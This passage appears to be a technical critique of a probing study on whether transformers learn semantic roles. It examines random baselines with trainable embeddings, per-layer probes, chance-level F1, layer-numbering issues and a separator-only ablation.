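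They conclude from these and related experiments that larger models spread role processing more widely. In Tiny, an average of 2.3 of the 4 attention and feed-forward layers accounted for 80% of the measured causal importance, compared with 7.3 of 16 in Medium. As a share of the model's layers, that is a fall from 58% to 46%, so by that measure role processing is more concentrated in the larger model.

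Better evidence for emergence comes from work that leaves the pre-trained model unchanged. In *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) used no probe. They compared prompts such as "The courier delivered the package to the", which calls for a destination such as "office", with "The courier delivered the package with the", which calls for an instrument such as "truck". They then traced which attention heads and feed-forward layers caused the different predictions. In Pythia-1B, for each of four roles, 20 of these components accounted for about 90% of the influence in the circuit identified for that role.

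This suggests that next-word prediction can produce specialised mechanisms for some roles, although the preposition is a strong clue to the role. Aljaafari and colleagues tested eight roles, including time, location and instrument, but not agent or theme, which together make up more than three-quarters of Griffiths and Musolesi's validation data.

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models represent agents (those who act) and patients (those acted on), and found much weaker evidence that they do. They used sentences such as "the tiger punched the panther", in which either animal could plausibly be the agent, because models can often use shortcuts to guess the roles in natural text. QA-SRL consists of natural text, so such shortcuts may have raised Griffiths and Musolesi's scores. In four pre-trained models, including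 BERT and GPT-2, the similarity between two sentences' vectors reflected their grammatical form, but not whether their roles were the same or reversed. Denning and colleagues found little role information in any subset of the hidden units, though some attention heads captured it robustly.

Their result does not rule out role information at individual words. They took each sentence's vector from one special position, usually the final full stop, and got similar results when they averaged over all the words. But if a model marked roles by adding one vector to the agent's hidden state and another to the patient's, swapping the two nouns would leave the average unchanged. A probe that reads each word separately, as Griffiths and Musolesi's does, could still detect the difference.

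## Does a random model with trainable embeddings remove the effect?

Griffiths and Musolesi attribute an advantage of 12 to 19 points to pre-training. They calculate it by subtracting the random baseline's score from the frozen model's. Both models train their embeddings and answer head on the same questions and labels, with the same number of trainable parameters. Whatever the embeddings learn from the labels should therefore raise both scores and cancel in the subtraction. Griffiths and Musolesi call the random model a "capacity-matched comparator" for this reason.

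The cancellation depends on an assumption. Let P and R be the strict-probe scores of the pre-trained and the random model, and let a and r be the points that embedding training adds to each. Then

gap = (P + a) − (R + r) = (P − R) + (a − r)

A reader who wants to know what pre-training left in the hidden states needs P − R. The gap equals P − R only if a = r, meaning that training the embeddings adds the same amount to a random model as to a pre-trained one. Equal numbers of trainable parameters do not guarantee this additivity assumption, because the effect of changing the embeddings depends on the blocks above them, and the blocks are what differs between the arms.

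### How much can embeddings get out of random blocks?

Zhong and Andreas studied this in 2024, in the work on untrained transformers mentioned earlier. They froze the randomly initialised blocks and trained only the token embeddings, the position vectors, and the output layer that turns the last hidden state into a prediction. They tested two-layer models on four tasks. In modular addition, the model adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 199. In retrieval, it reads up to 30 pairs of a marker and a value, then one of the markers again, and must return its value. The other two tasks are adding ten-digit numbers and deciding whether a string of up to 60 brackets is balanced.

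| Task | Random blocks, width 1,024 | Random blocks, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100.0% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Retrieval | 100.0% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Decimal addition | 100.0% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Bracket matching | 100.0% | 87.3% | 100.0% |

The wide random models had not simply memorised the answers. The test pairs for modular addition were absent from the training data, and the other tasks used new examples throughout training. The number of trainable parameters could also be very small. For bracket matching, which has a vocabulary of four tokens, the token embeddings had 4,096 parameters and the position vectors had 81,920, compared with about 25 million frozen weights.

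Zhong and Andreas also varied which parts of the model they trained. Training only the output layer amounts to a strict probe on a random network. Training the token embeddings as well, with the position vectors fixed, most closely matches Griffiths and Musolesi's baseline. The last column below gives an estimate of r for each task, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Task | Output layer only | Output layer and token embeddings | Gain |
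|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.4% | 100.0% | 99.6 |
| Retrieval | 17.7% | 98.5% | 80.8 |
| Decimal addition | 27.3% | 48.5% | 21.2 |
| Bracket matching | 92.3% | 100.0% | 7.7 |

With the same architecture and width, the gain ranges from 8 points to almost 100. The gain is small for bracket matching because the strict probe leaves little room for improvement. For decimal addition, the fixed position vectors limit accuracy, which reaches 100% when they are trained too.

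This matters for the semantic-role study because Griffiths and Musolesi freeze the position vectors. The pre-trained model keeps position vectors that were trained with its blocks, while the random model presumably keeps random ones. On a task that depends on word order, this could lower the random model's score and widen the gap between the two.

Random blocks are much less useful for storing arbitrary facts. Zhong and Andreas generated a random table that assigned a number from 0 to 511 to each of 262,144 pairs of tokens, and trained two-layer models of width 128 to memorise it. Each entry takes 9 bits to store. A fully trained model learned 80.5% of the table, or 2.88 bits per trainable parameter, while a model with random blocks learned 4.5%, or 0.41 bits per trainable parameter.

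Random models with trainable embeddings also did much worse than fully trained models on ordinary text. On a collection of simple children's stories, a random model with about 10 million trainable parameters reached a prediction loss of 2.64 (lower is better), about the same as a fully trained model with 0.7 million parameters. The best fully trained models reached 1.35. The random model's stories were mostly grammatical but made little sense. Random models with two layers did better than those with four.

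### Why do width and task matter so much?

Zhong and Andreas explain their results by "subspace selection". A random network computes different functions depending on which region of its vector space the inputs occupy. Training the embeddings moves the inputs into a low-dimensional subspace where the network's existing computation happens to match the task. A wider network has more of these subspaces, and a task that needs few dimensions is easier to fit into one.

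Their most direct test was to train the embeddings of a random transformer to imitate the outputs of a smaller one. The error rose sharply as the width of the imitated model increased from 12 to 16 to 32. They also measured how much of the variation in the vectors lay along the ten most important directions. For modular addition, these directions accounted for 73% of the variation in the embeddings with random blocks and 42% with full training. But in the retrieval task, the hidden states after the first layer were much less concentrated in the random model (30%) than in the fully trained one (84%).

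The scale of the random weights may also matter. Zhong and Andreas drew the attention weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 at every width. GPT-2-type models rescale each vector to a length of about √d before attention, where d is the width. By a rough calculation, attention scores at width 16 cannot go much beyond ±0.1 whatever the embeddings are, so no position can receive more than about 1.2 times the weight of another. At width 1,024 the limit is in the dozens, so trained embeddings can make attention pick out a single position. A narrow random model may therefore fail because its attention is almost uniform, even if it has enough dimensions for the task. The fully trained model shows that 16 dimensions are enough for modular addition.

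Later theory supports the idea that a random network can do a great deal with the right inputs, at a price in width. Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026), in *Fixed Universal Transformers*, considered transformers with attention but no feed-forward layers. They proved that a sufficiently wide random transformer can, with probability 1, reproduce any smaller one with the same number of layers and heads, given a suitable embedding matrix. Information can take H^L routes through L layers with H attention heads each, and the proof reserves a separate part of the embedding for each route. With more than one head, a sufficient width is

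m = 2H(H^L − 1)/(H − 1) × k + H^L × d

where k is the size of each head and d is the width of the model to be imitated. For a model with the shape of Griffiths and Musolesi's Tiny (2 layers, 2 heads of size 64, width 128), this gives 1,280, or ten times Tiny's width. For the shape of Medium (8 layers, 12 heads of size 64, width 768), it gives about 390 billion. A cleverer construction might need less, but Liu and colleagues also proved that any method that imitates all such models by copying their attention patterns needs a width above H^(L/2), which is 20,736 for Medium's shape. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that random blocks of width 768 could match pre-trained ones of the same width.

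Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved a related result for prompts, which are extra input vectors placed before the actual input. Earlier proofs of this kind relied on weights specially constructed to respond to prompts, as *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out. Hsu and Lai used a single attention layer with random weights. Each prompt vector stores one example xᵢ together with its label yᵢ, and the frozen attention layer then computes approximately

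output(x) = Σ exp(−|x − xᵢ|²/2h²) yᵢ / Σ exp(−|x − xᵢ|²/2h²)

This is an average of the stored labels, weighted toward examples close to the input x, and h sets how quickly an example's weight falls with distance. All the information about the task is in the prompt, and the random layer only retrieves it.

The lookup needs many more prompt vectors as the input dimension grows. For a reasonably smooth function on a two-dimensional surface, halving the average squared error takes about four times as many prompt vectors, and in ten dimensions it takes about 64 times as many. The result also doesn't show that training would find these prompts, only that they exist.

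In practice, wide random layers can still fail to learn a task. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compared six frozen layers of Google's Gemma 4 31B with six random layers of the same width, 5,376. The random layers did worse at copying, addition and predicting a cellular automaton, a row of cells that changes by a fixed rule. On the automaton, their training loss stayed at the level of random guessing for 50,000 steps.

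A random baseline's accuracy can therefore fall almost anywhere between 0 and 100%. On bracket matching, a strict probe on random blocks scores 92.3%, so a perfect pre-trained model would score only 7.7 points higher. On modular addition at width 16, the baseline is close to zero, so almost any success by the pre-trained model would count as a benefit of pre-training. Neither gap would measure how much task information the pre-trained model contained before its embeddings changed.

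### Do both arms gain equally on semantic roles?

Griffiths and Musolesi ran both arms twice, once with all token embeddings trainable and once with only the separator embedding trainable. Subtracting the second score from the first shows how much training the other embeddings added to the score. The table is calculated from their average F1 scores and assumes that the two sets of runs differed only in which embeddings were trainable.

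| Model | Gain with pre-trained blocks | Gain with random blocks | Difference between the gains | Gap in the main experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | +12.5 | −0.2 | 12.7 | 12.2 |
| Small | +11.7 | −2.1 | 13.8 | 14.3 |
| Base | +13.1 | −2.3 | 15.4 | 18.1 |
| Medium | +13.1 | −1.9 | 15.0 | 18.6 |

The effects of pre-training and training the embeddings are not additive at any size. Training the whole vocabulary adds about 12 or 13 points to the pre-trained models but does not improve the random ones. At the three larger sizes, the random models lose about two points, more than the variation between seeds would explain.

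The fourth column estimates a − r, excluding any effect of training the separator. It accounts for about 81% of the main gap in Medium, 85% in Base and practically all of it in Small and Tiny. The rest is the advantage that pre-trained blocks have when only the separator can change. Subtracting the baseline therefore removed almost none of the adaptation effect, because the random arm had almost none.

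In their conclusion, Griffiths and Musolesi still credit pre-training with the full 12-to-19-point gap. Pre-training does cause the gap, but most of it appears only when the embeddings of ordinary words are trained on the questions.

### Why does only the pre-trained model gain?

The interpretation most favourable to the study is that the frozen blocks already compute something useful about roles but need their input in a different form. Random blocks don't compute anything useful about roles, so re-encoding the input cannot help them. But the calculation makes the original version of this argument harder to defend. The separator was trainable in both sets of runs, so the 12 to 13 points come from changing the vectors of ordinary words. The unfamiliar format might explain why this helps with the words in questions such as "Who did someone beat?", which are rare in Wikipedia articles, but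 it is a weaker explanation for the words in the sentences themselves.

Another possibility is that pre-trained blocks are better at passing on what the embeddings learn from the labels. The earlier result with trained prefixes suggests this, since a prefix could make a pre-trained GPT-2 reproduce random labels but failed almost completely with an untrained one. Near-uniform attention could explain the difference. If Griffiths and Musolesi used GPT-2's usual starting weights, attention scores in their untrained Medium model would typically vary by only about 0.3. A retrained vector for "when" would then influence every word of the sentence in much the same way and do little to change their ranking. Training the embeddings can sharpen attention, but only after it finds the right directions.

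*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) reports that transformers with frozen random query and key weights predicted text almost as well as standard ones when their other weights were trained. The models failed at retrieval when the attention scores themselves were random and stayed fixed regardless of the input. Random query and key weights can therefore work if training can adapt the vectors that reach them. In the random baseline, only the embeddings can adapt, and every later layer receives them after the random layers below have transformed them.

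The results count against the simplest version of the adaptation worry, that the embeddings learn the task largely on their own. Residual connections carry a word's own vector through random blocks too, so if it were enough to mark "yesterday" and "1998" as likely answers, the random models should have gained from it, and they did not. Whatever the embeddings learned in the pre-trained arm needed the pre-trained blocks, or the pre-trained word vectors, to be useful.

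Overfitting could explain why the random models lost points. They may have fitted their embeddings to particular training examples in a way that did not carry over to the validation questions. They probably had room for it. At 0.41 bits per trainable parameter, Tiny's embeddings could store about 1.6 million bits, whereas the answers to 11,318 training questions take roughly 100,000 bits if a sentence has about 25 tokens. (The storage rate comes from a different task, so this is only an order of magnitude.)

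Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, found direct evidence that probes on random models rely on memorisation. From 17 probing datasets, they removed the test items that also occurred in the training data with only one label. In 11 of the datasets, accuracy fell further with random encoders than with pre-trained ones. For semantic roles, where about 32% of the test items were removed, the accuracy of a linear probe fell by 12.8% with a random BERT and by 7.5% with the pre-trained one, to 44.5% and 67.8%. The encoders were fully frozen, and trainable embeddings would make memorising even easier.

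Overfitting can explain only a small part of the difference between the arms. Even if it caused the random models' entire drop in performance, and they would otherwise have shown no change, the pre-trained models would still have gained 12 to 13 points more. To explain the rest, overfitting would have to be masking a large real gain in the random arm, which is unlikely because Griffiths and Musolesi stopped training when results no longer improved. A poorly chosen learning rate is another possible explanation, since a rate that suits pre-trained blocks may not suit random ones.

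A control task with random labels could help distinguish the two larger explanations, re-encoding and better transmission. If pre-trained blocks only transmit fitted information better, the pre-trained arm should also do much better on the control task when both arms have trainable embeddings. Its advantage should be much larger on the real labels than on the random ones if the blocks contribute knowledge of roles. Scoring the validation questions whose answer words never occurred in training would also help, because those words' embeddings received no training.

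### The missing arm

The two arms may also differ in their starting word vectors. Griffiths and Musolesi define the baseline as "a randomly initialized (untrained) model" whose embeddings then train on the questions. Read literally, this means that its word vectors also started out random. But they also write that only the source of the transformer weights differs between the arms, which would require both to start from the same word vectors. The literal reading fits the definition better, and it leaves two of the four combinations of pretrained or random blocks and word vectors untested. The scores below are for Medium.

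| Word vectors at the start | Pre-trained blocks | Random blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 44.7 | not tested |
| Random | not tested | 26.1 |

The comparison lacks an important arm that combines pre-trained word vectors with random blocks. Pre-trained vectors tend to place words with similar uses close together. In these models they also served as the output weights during pre-training, so they were trained to help predict the next word. A word that never occurs in the probing data therefore keeps a useful vector in the pre-trained arm but a meaningless one in the random arm.

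Some of the 18.6-point gap might therefore come from the word vectors. This would weaken the claim of emergence, because Griffiths and Musolesi use that term only for information in the transformer weights, not in the trainable embeddings. The missing arm would split the gap between the pre-trained blocks and the pre-trained word vectors. If it scored 35, for example, the blocks would account for 9.7 points and the word vectors for 8.9. The same uncertainty affects the separator-only runs, where the other word vectors keep their starting values.

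The place-name experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses this combination without training the embeddings. The paper recommends choosing the random model to fit the question and reporting the choice. Randomising every weight tests whether training matters at all, while randomising only the blocks tests whether a result was already present in the embeddings.

It also gives a formula for the statistical test. With B random models,

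p = (1 + number of random models that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

With five random models, p cannot fall below 1/6, or about 0.17, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 models. This limit hardly matters for gaps as large as those in the main experiment, but it would matter for a gap of two or three points.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised Pythia models, including the embeddings in some cases and keeping the trained embeddings in others. They applied sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into many features that are each rarely active, and scored how well another language model could describe those features. The scores were often similar for trained and random models, whether or not the embeddings were random. They fell to nearly chance only when every occurrence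 of a word received a new random vector, which suggests that a consistent vector for each word was enough for these scores.

Features in the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas those in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in the later layers. This suggests that random blocks preserve which word is present but compute little else from it. In the missing arm, the blocks would probably pass on much of the information in the pre-trained word vectors.

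Heap and colleagues also found that their results depended on how they randomised the weights. Random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model's than Pythia's actual starting weights did. A baseline for a probe with trainable embeddings may be just as sensitive to this choice, because the scale of the weights strongly limits attention.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found a clearer difference between trained and random models when it searched for meaningful features in single dimensions of the hidden states. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, three trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84, and their random counterparts scored between 0.60 and 0.68. The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings that pass through the random layers.

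None of these studies trained the embeddings, so they show what random blocks preserve but not how much embedding training could add. Testing random blocks with trainable embeddings would take little compute, because it reuses the existing word vectors and needs no new pre-training. For Medium, Griffiths and Musolesi estimate about 390 hours of computing for pre-training and about 10 for fine-tuning.

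## What do per-layer probes show when no embedding has changed?

A random baseline also trains its own embeddings, so subtracting its score cannot show what the pre-trained model encoded before its embeddings changed. Per-layer probes on the untouched model test this directly. Griffiths and Musolesi fitted such probes to four models, and the best layer in each scored between 17 and 31 F1. These scores contain no adaptation effect, but they are hard to judge because the study reports no random baseline for them.

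### Two curves for one model

The method produces two curves of probe score against depth:

1. Run the untouched pre-trained model on the probing data and store the hidden states of every layer.
2. Fit one probe to each layer's hidden states and score it on other examples.
3. Train the embeddings together with a probe on the top layer, keeping the blocks frozen.
4. Repeat the first two steps on the adapted model, with new probes.

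The distance between the curves estimates the adaptation effect at each layer ℓ:

adaptation effect(ℓ) = F1(ℓ) after embedding training − F1(ℓ) before

The blocks are the same both times, so any change in the hidden states comes from the new embeddings. If the probe's score rises at the embedding layer, before any block, training has marked individual words as likely answers, because no other word can affect a hidden state at that point. If only the higher layers improve, the new embeddings don't help until the blocks have processed them.

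Griffiths and Musolesi plot both curves and shade the area between them. They fitted each per-layer probe on only 500 examples, whereas the embeddings had already been trained on the main experiment's training questions. The second curve therefore benefits from labels that the first curve's probes were not trained on, and part of the gap might close if those probes had more examples. At the lower layers, the gap may also be understated, because the embeddings were trained for a probe at the top, and embeddings trained for a probe on the second layer might help that layer more.

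### What did the untouched models score?

Griffiths and Musolesi report F1 scores of 10 to 26% for the untouched representations across all layers and model sizes. They also probed the models at every fifth epoch of pre-training and report the best layer at the last checkpoint. The table adds their results for GPT-2.

| Model | Best layer, as labelled | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny (2 blocks) | block_1 | 17.2 |
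| Small (4 blocks) | final_norm | 22.5 |
| Base (6 blocks) | block_5 | 26.3 |
| Medium (8 blocks) | block_7 | 30.8 |
| GPT-2 Small (12 blocks) | layer 11 | 31.2 |
| GPT-2 Medium (24 blocks) | layer 17 | 35.1 |

Medium's 30.8 is well above the stated range. The upper limit of 26 matches Base, so the range may come from an earlier checkpoint of Medium or from a different set of examples. The lower limit doesn't quite fit either, because the embedding layer scored about 10 points below the blocks, which would put Tiny's embedding layer at roughly 7.

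GPT-2 Small scored barely higher than Medium, although it has the same width, four more blocks and, by Griffiths and Musolesi's estimate, about 80 times as many training tokens per parameter. They expect a better-trained Medium to score higher, but this result gives little support for that. The result may also mean that the probing set-up limits the scores of all these models.

The separator is one possible cause. The method's main strength is that no role labels can have entered the untouched models through the embeddings, but [SEP] is still unfamiliar to these models and may lower their scores. The size of this effect is unclear, though a complete failure to separate the two parts seems unlikely because each question already ends in a question mark, a familiar boundary. Still, a low score on an untouched model is weaker evidence that role information is absent than a high score is that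 it is present.

Probe accuracy also depends on the number of training examples. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a linear probe for ten emotions improved from 58.7% to 63.6% accuracy when its training set grew from 80 to 320 examples per emotion. Medium's start vector has 768 numbers, while Tiny's has only 128. With 500 examples, a probe on Medium has more than one number to fit per example, so it can easily fit the training questions in ways that do not carry over to new ones.

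For these reasons, the per-layer scores are not directly comparable with those of the main experiment. The random models in the main experiment trained their whole embedding matrix on the full training set. Subtracting their baseline from the best per-layer score gives −7.0 points for Tiny and +4.7 for Medium, but the negative result is not evidence that pre-training made Tiny worse at semantic roles than a random network. Medium scores 30.8 in the per-layer probe and 44.7 with trainable embeddings. This 14-point gap is only a rough guide to the adaptation effect, because the two probes may have learned from very different numbers of examples.

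### Is 17% above chance?

Griffiths and Musolesi write that the per-layer probes recover "above-chance F1" in Tiny and Small. They report no per-layer random baseline to support this.

Chance is well above zero for this score. Suppose a probe ignores the question and always marks the whole sentence. If the sentence has 25 words and the answer has three, the precision is 3/25 and the recall is 1, so

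F1 = 2 × 0.12 × 1 / (0.12 + 1) ≈ 0.21

or 21 on the study's scale. That is more than Tiny's best layer scored and almost as much as Small's. The exact figure depends on the lengths of the sentences and answers, and a trained probe might not find this strategy, but a score of 17 is clearly not enough on its own to show that a model represents roles.

The right comparison is a randomly initialized model with the same architecture, whose embeddings also stay fixed, with one probe per layer fitted on the same 500 examples. Each layer needs its own baseline because each random block changes the hidden states a little more. This comparison would have taken little extra work, since the study already probed checkpoints throughout pre-training and needed only one more, from before the first training step.

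In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) probed every stage of six models of brain recordings and compared each model with a randomly initialised twin. For one model, the task was to tell which of two movements a person was imagining. An early stage scored 0.708 and the output scored 0.507, where chance was 0.5. The untrained twin had the same early peak, so the architecture was enough to produce it. Without the twin, the scores would look like those of a model that had learned the signal and then lost it.

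### The embedding layer as a floor

The embedding layer provides another baseline and requires no extra work. Its hidden states contain a word and its position but no context, so its score shows how well a probe can do from the words alone. In the emotion study, chance accuracy was 10%, and the probe on layer 11 reached 63.6%. A probe on the embeddings reached 54.5%, almost the same as a classifier that used only weighted word counts (54.6%). The layers added about 9 of the roughly 54 points above chance.

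In the semantic-role study, the 10-point gap means that single words could account for roughly two-thirds of Medium's best score. The other third depends on the blocks, but it doesn't necessarily require information about roles, since a probe on the embeddings has no access to the question and one round of attention can add it. The embedding floor helps to show what the blocks add, but even random blocks mix words together to some extent, so a random baseline is still needed to show what pre-training adds.

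A more demanding floor would give the probe the embeddings of both the candidate word and the question. The probe would need to multiply the two, because a linear probe would add the same question term to every candidate's score and leave their ranking unchanged. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends choosing floors to fit the scientific question and, where several are reasonable, testing a series in which each includes the previous one. For semantic roles, the series could start with the word alone, then add the question, then the neighbouring words.

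Garg also sets a ceiling, the best score that anyone could get from the full input, and reports

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one test, small transformers had to infer a hidden quantity from simulated study results. When the data became noisier, the probe's score (the share of variation it explained) fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the highest achievable score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe reached about the same share of that maximum before (78%) and after (82%), so its lower score didn't show that the model's representation had become worse. A gain of 10 F1 points over the embedding layer is similarly hard to judge without knowing the largest possible gain.

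Subtracting the floor can also understate what a layer adds, because the layer may have gained context while losing some of the word information in the embedding. Conditional probing avoids this by comparing a probe on the embedding alone with a probe on the embedding and the layer's hidden state together. Suppose the embedding scores 20, the layer 31 and the two together 35. Subtracting the floor gives a gain of 11 points, while conditional probing gives 15. The difference could matter in the middle layers, where word identity is hardest for a linear probe to read.

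### Which layer is the best one?

Inconsistent layer numbering makes a curve easy to misread. Griffiths and Musolesi label Tiny's best layer "L2" in a figure and "block_1" in a table. Both labels can refer to the second block if layer zero is the embedding layer in the figure and the first block in the table. But for Base and Medium, the labels are L5 and L7 in the figure and block_5 and block_7 in the table, so the figure seems to mix the two conventions.

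This affects their conclusion that the best layer gets deeper as models grow. If the blocks are numbered from zero, the best layer is the last block in Tiny, Base and Medium, and the normalisation step right after it in Small. The best layer is then at the top of every model and gets deeper only because larger models have more layers.

The relative depth of the best layer shows no common trend across the replications. It falls from 92% in GPT-2 Small to 71% in GPT-2 Medium, but rises from 17% to 33% to 42% across three sizes of Pythia. These percentages also depend on how the layers are numbered. Layer 11 of GPT-2 Small is the last block if the first block is layer 0, but the second-to-last if the embedding layer is layer 0.

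Software details can also affect which hidden states a probe reads. The widely used Hugging Face library returns one more set of hidden states than the model has layers, because entry 0 is the embedding output (*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, 2026). *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) notes that in GPT-NeoX, the architecture behind Pythia, the last entry comes after the final normalisation, so the list does not include the raw output of the last block. In Mamba, which uses a recurrent state instead of attention, storing the wrong one of two outputs gives hidden states from one block too early, without an error message. These differ from the correct ones by 31% in the middle of the model and by more than 90% at either end.

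Even with correct labels, the choice of "best layer" may be arbitrary. In Jiang's experiments on nested brackets, probes reached 100% accuracy at two to four consecutive layers, and the layer selected as best changed with the random seed. Jiang therefore reports the shallowest layer whose accuracy is within half a percentage point of the maximum.

Choosing the layer by its test score also inflates that score, because the highest of several noisy results is partly luck. Jeon and colleagues found that this practice raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average, and by 0.191 in the worst case, compared with choosing the layer on separate validation data. Medium's 30.8 would have the same bias if its layer was chosen and scored on the same questions. The bias tends to grow with the number of layers, so it could also exaggerate the improvement from Tiny to Medium.

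### The readout changes the curve

The layer where a probe performs best can depend on the readout, the rule that turns a text's hidden states into the probe's input. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to every layer of 25 models, including the embedding layer. The best layer was in the first third of the model in 61% of runs when the probe received the average over all tokens, and in the last third in 67% of runs when it received only the [CLS] token at the start of the text. All the runs with averaging were classification tasks, so the task might explain some of this difference. But their counts imply that the other readouts peaked that early in only 23% of classification runs.

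This makes sense because an average over the embeddings already includes every word, whereas a single token's representation gets information about the others only through attention. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. Averages seemed to keep useful information about word choice in the early layers, but the last token generally worked better in the deeper ones.

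A bad readout can hide information completely. *Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026) tested whether a frozen Mamba model could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. A probe on the model's raw final state gave all 1,043 test sentences the same label, so its correlation with the right answers was zero. A probe on the average of the same model's token outputs had a correlation of 0.25.

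But a poor readout does not explain every low score. In *Frozen but Not Always Accessible*, Datta, Shatabda and Rahman (2026) compared several readouts on frozen DNA models. The probes recovered 95 to 100% of fine-tuned performance at recognising promoters, where broad sequence patterns help, but only 60 to 88% at finding splice sites, which depend on exact local changes. The contrast remained when they chose the readout using validation data.

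In the semantic-role study, the answer head scores each position separately, so it can't use the following verb when it scores the first noun. A readout that combined the hidden states at the noun and the verb might recover more role information from the same unmodified model.

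## How much remains when only the separator token can change?

When only the separator's embedding can change, the advantage of pre-trained blocks over random ones shrinks to at most 3.6 F1 points, compared with 12 to 19 in the main experiment. Griffiths and Musolesi ran this ablation as a stricter control. The blocks, the position vectors and the vectors of all ordinary words keep their starting values, and only the [SEP] vector and the answer head are trained. In Medium, this leaves about 2,300 trainable numbers instead of about 23 million.

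### What did the ablation find?

The scores are averages over five seeds. The last column repeats the gaps from the main experiment, where all token embeddings could train.

| Model | Numbers trained | Pre-trained blocks | Random blocks | Gap | p | Gap in the main experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 384 | 23.9 | 24.4 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 12.2 |
| Small | 768 | 27.9 | 27.4 | +0.5 | 0.59 | 14.3 |
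| Base | 1,536 | 30.5 | 27.8 | +2.7 | 0.004 | 18.1 |
| Medium | 2,304 | 31.6 | 28.0 | +3.6 | 0.002 | 18.6 |

Griffiths and Musolesi report the two significant p-values in their main text but give the sizes of the gaps only in an appendix. In Medium, about a fifth of the 18.6-point gap remains in the ablation, but a reader of the main text could easily think the ablation confirms the whole gap. The p-values show only that the remaining gap is consistent across seeds.

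The results for Tiny and Small also don't show that the gap is zero in those models. The published figures are consistent with a paired t-test over five seeds. If that was the test used, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about −1.9 to +2.9 points for Small and +2.2 to +5.0 for Medium, so Small's true gap could be as large as the one measured in Base.

The emergence score changes even more than the gap. For Medium, the separator-only scores give

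(31.6 − 28.0) / (65.8 − 28.0) = 3.6 / 37.8 ≈ 0.10

compared with 0.47 in the main experiment. This is a calculation from the published scores, and Griffiths and Musolesi do not report it. It is a demanding measure, because the 65.8 comes from a model in which everything could train, embeddings included. The same calculation gives about −0.02 for Tiny, 0.02 for Small and 0.08 for Base. The score therefore rises with model size in the ablation, whereas it fell from 0.60 to 0.47 in the main experiment. Any claim about how emergence changes with scale depends on whether ordinary word vectors may train.

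The ablation also tests the original reason for training the embeddings, which was the unfamiliar role of [SEP]. In Medium, the best per-layer probe on the untouched model scored 30.8, and the separator-only run scored 31.6. If the unfamiliar separator had been the main obstacle, Medium should have gained far more than 0.8 points. The smaller models gained more, with 4.2 points in Base, 5.4 in Small and 6.7 in Tiny. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of probe may have had different amounts of training data.

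### What can one token do in one attention layer?

Suppose that a word in the sentence can attend to only two positions, the separator and "dog". Attention turns scores into weights by

weight of j = exp(score of j) / Σₖ exp(score of k)

so two equal scores give weights of 1/2 and 1/2. If training raises the separator's score by ln 3, its exponential triples and the weights become 3/4 and 1/4. "Dog" loses half of its weight although its own score has not changed.

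When there are more words, their attention weights all shrink by the same factor. In the next example, "yesterday" attends to "dog", "child" and the separator, and training raises the separator's score by ln 5.

| Position | exp(score) before | Weight before | exp(score) after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/4 |
| child | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/8 |
| [SEP] | 1 | 1/4 | 5 | 5/8 |

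"Dog" gets twice as much attention as "child" both times. In this layer, no value of the separator's vector can change that ratio.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, studied how trained input vectors of this kind influence a model's internal computation. Let α be the weight on the trained vector, v its value vector, and t the output that attention would produce from the other tokens alone. Petrov and colleagues showed that the new output is

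αv + (1 − α)t

The trained vector therefore shrinks the original output and adds a vector in a fixed direction. In the first block, v comes only from the separator's own input, so it is the same whatever the question and sentence contain. (In Griffiths and Musolesi's models, it also varies with the length of the question, because the frozen position vector is part of that input.)

This still allows a crude kind of adaptation, because α depends on which word is attending to the separator. Suppose v adds 4 points to the probe's start score at full weight. If "dog" gives the separator a weight of 3/4 and "in" gives it 1/4, the separator adds 3 points to the score for "dog" and 1 to the score for "in". Training could therefore favour the kinds of words that often begin an answer. It would favour them for almost any question, since the question's words influence α only by competing with the separator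 for attention.

How large α becomes in practice is uncertain. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that trained prefixes substantially change attention in real models, contrary to the view that they cannot alter it. But its formula has the same form as the one above, so the disagreement seems to be about the size of α, not the ratios between the other tokens. According to the paper, α should be small when the input is long relative to the prefix, as it is for the separator. However, in *Progressive Cramming* (2026), Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues trained single vectors to make frozen models reproduce whole passages, and these vectors took 20 to 60% of the attention in intermediate layers.

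Petrov and colleagues also tested how the limit affects learning. They trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to sort ten digits in ascending order, then tried to adapt it to descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy, while a trained prefix of one vector reached 0%, because the model kept attending to the smallest digits first. When pre-training had instead mixed four tasks (ascending sort, descending sort, adding one and adding two), a trained prefix could select any one of them with at least 90% accuracy.

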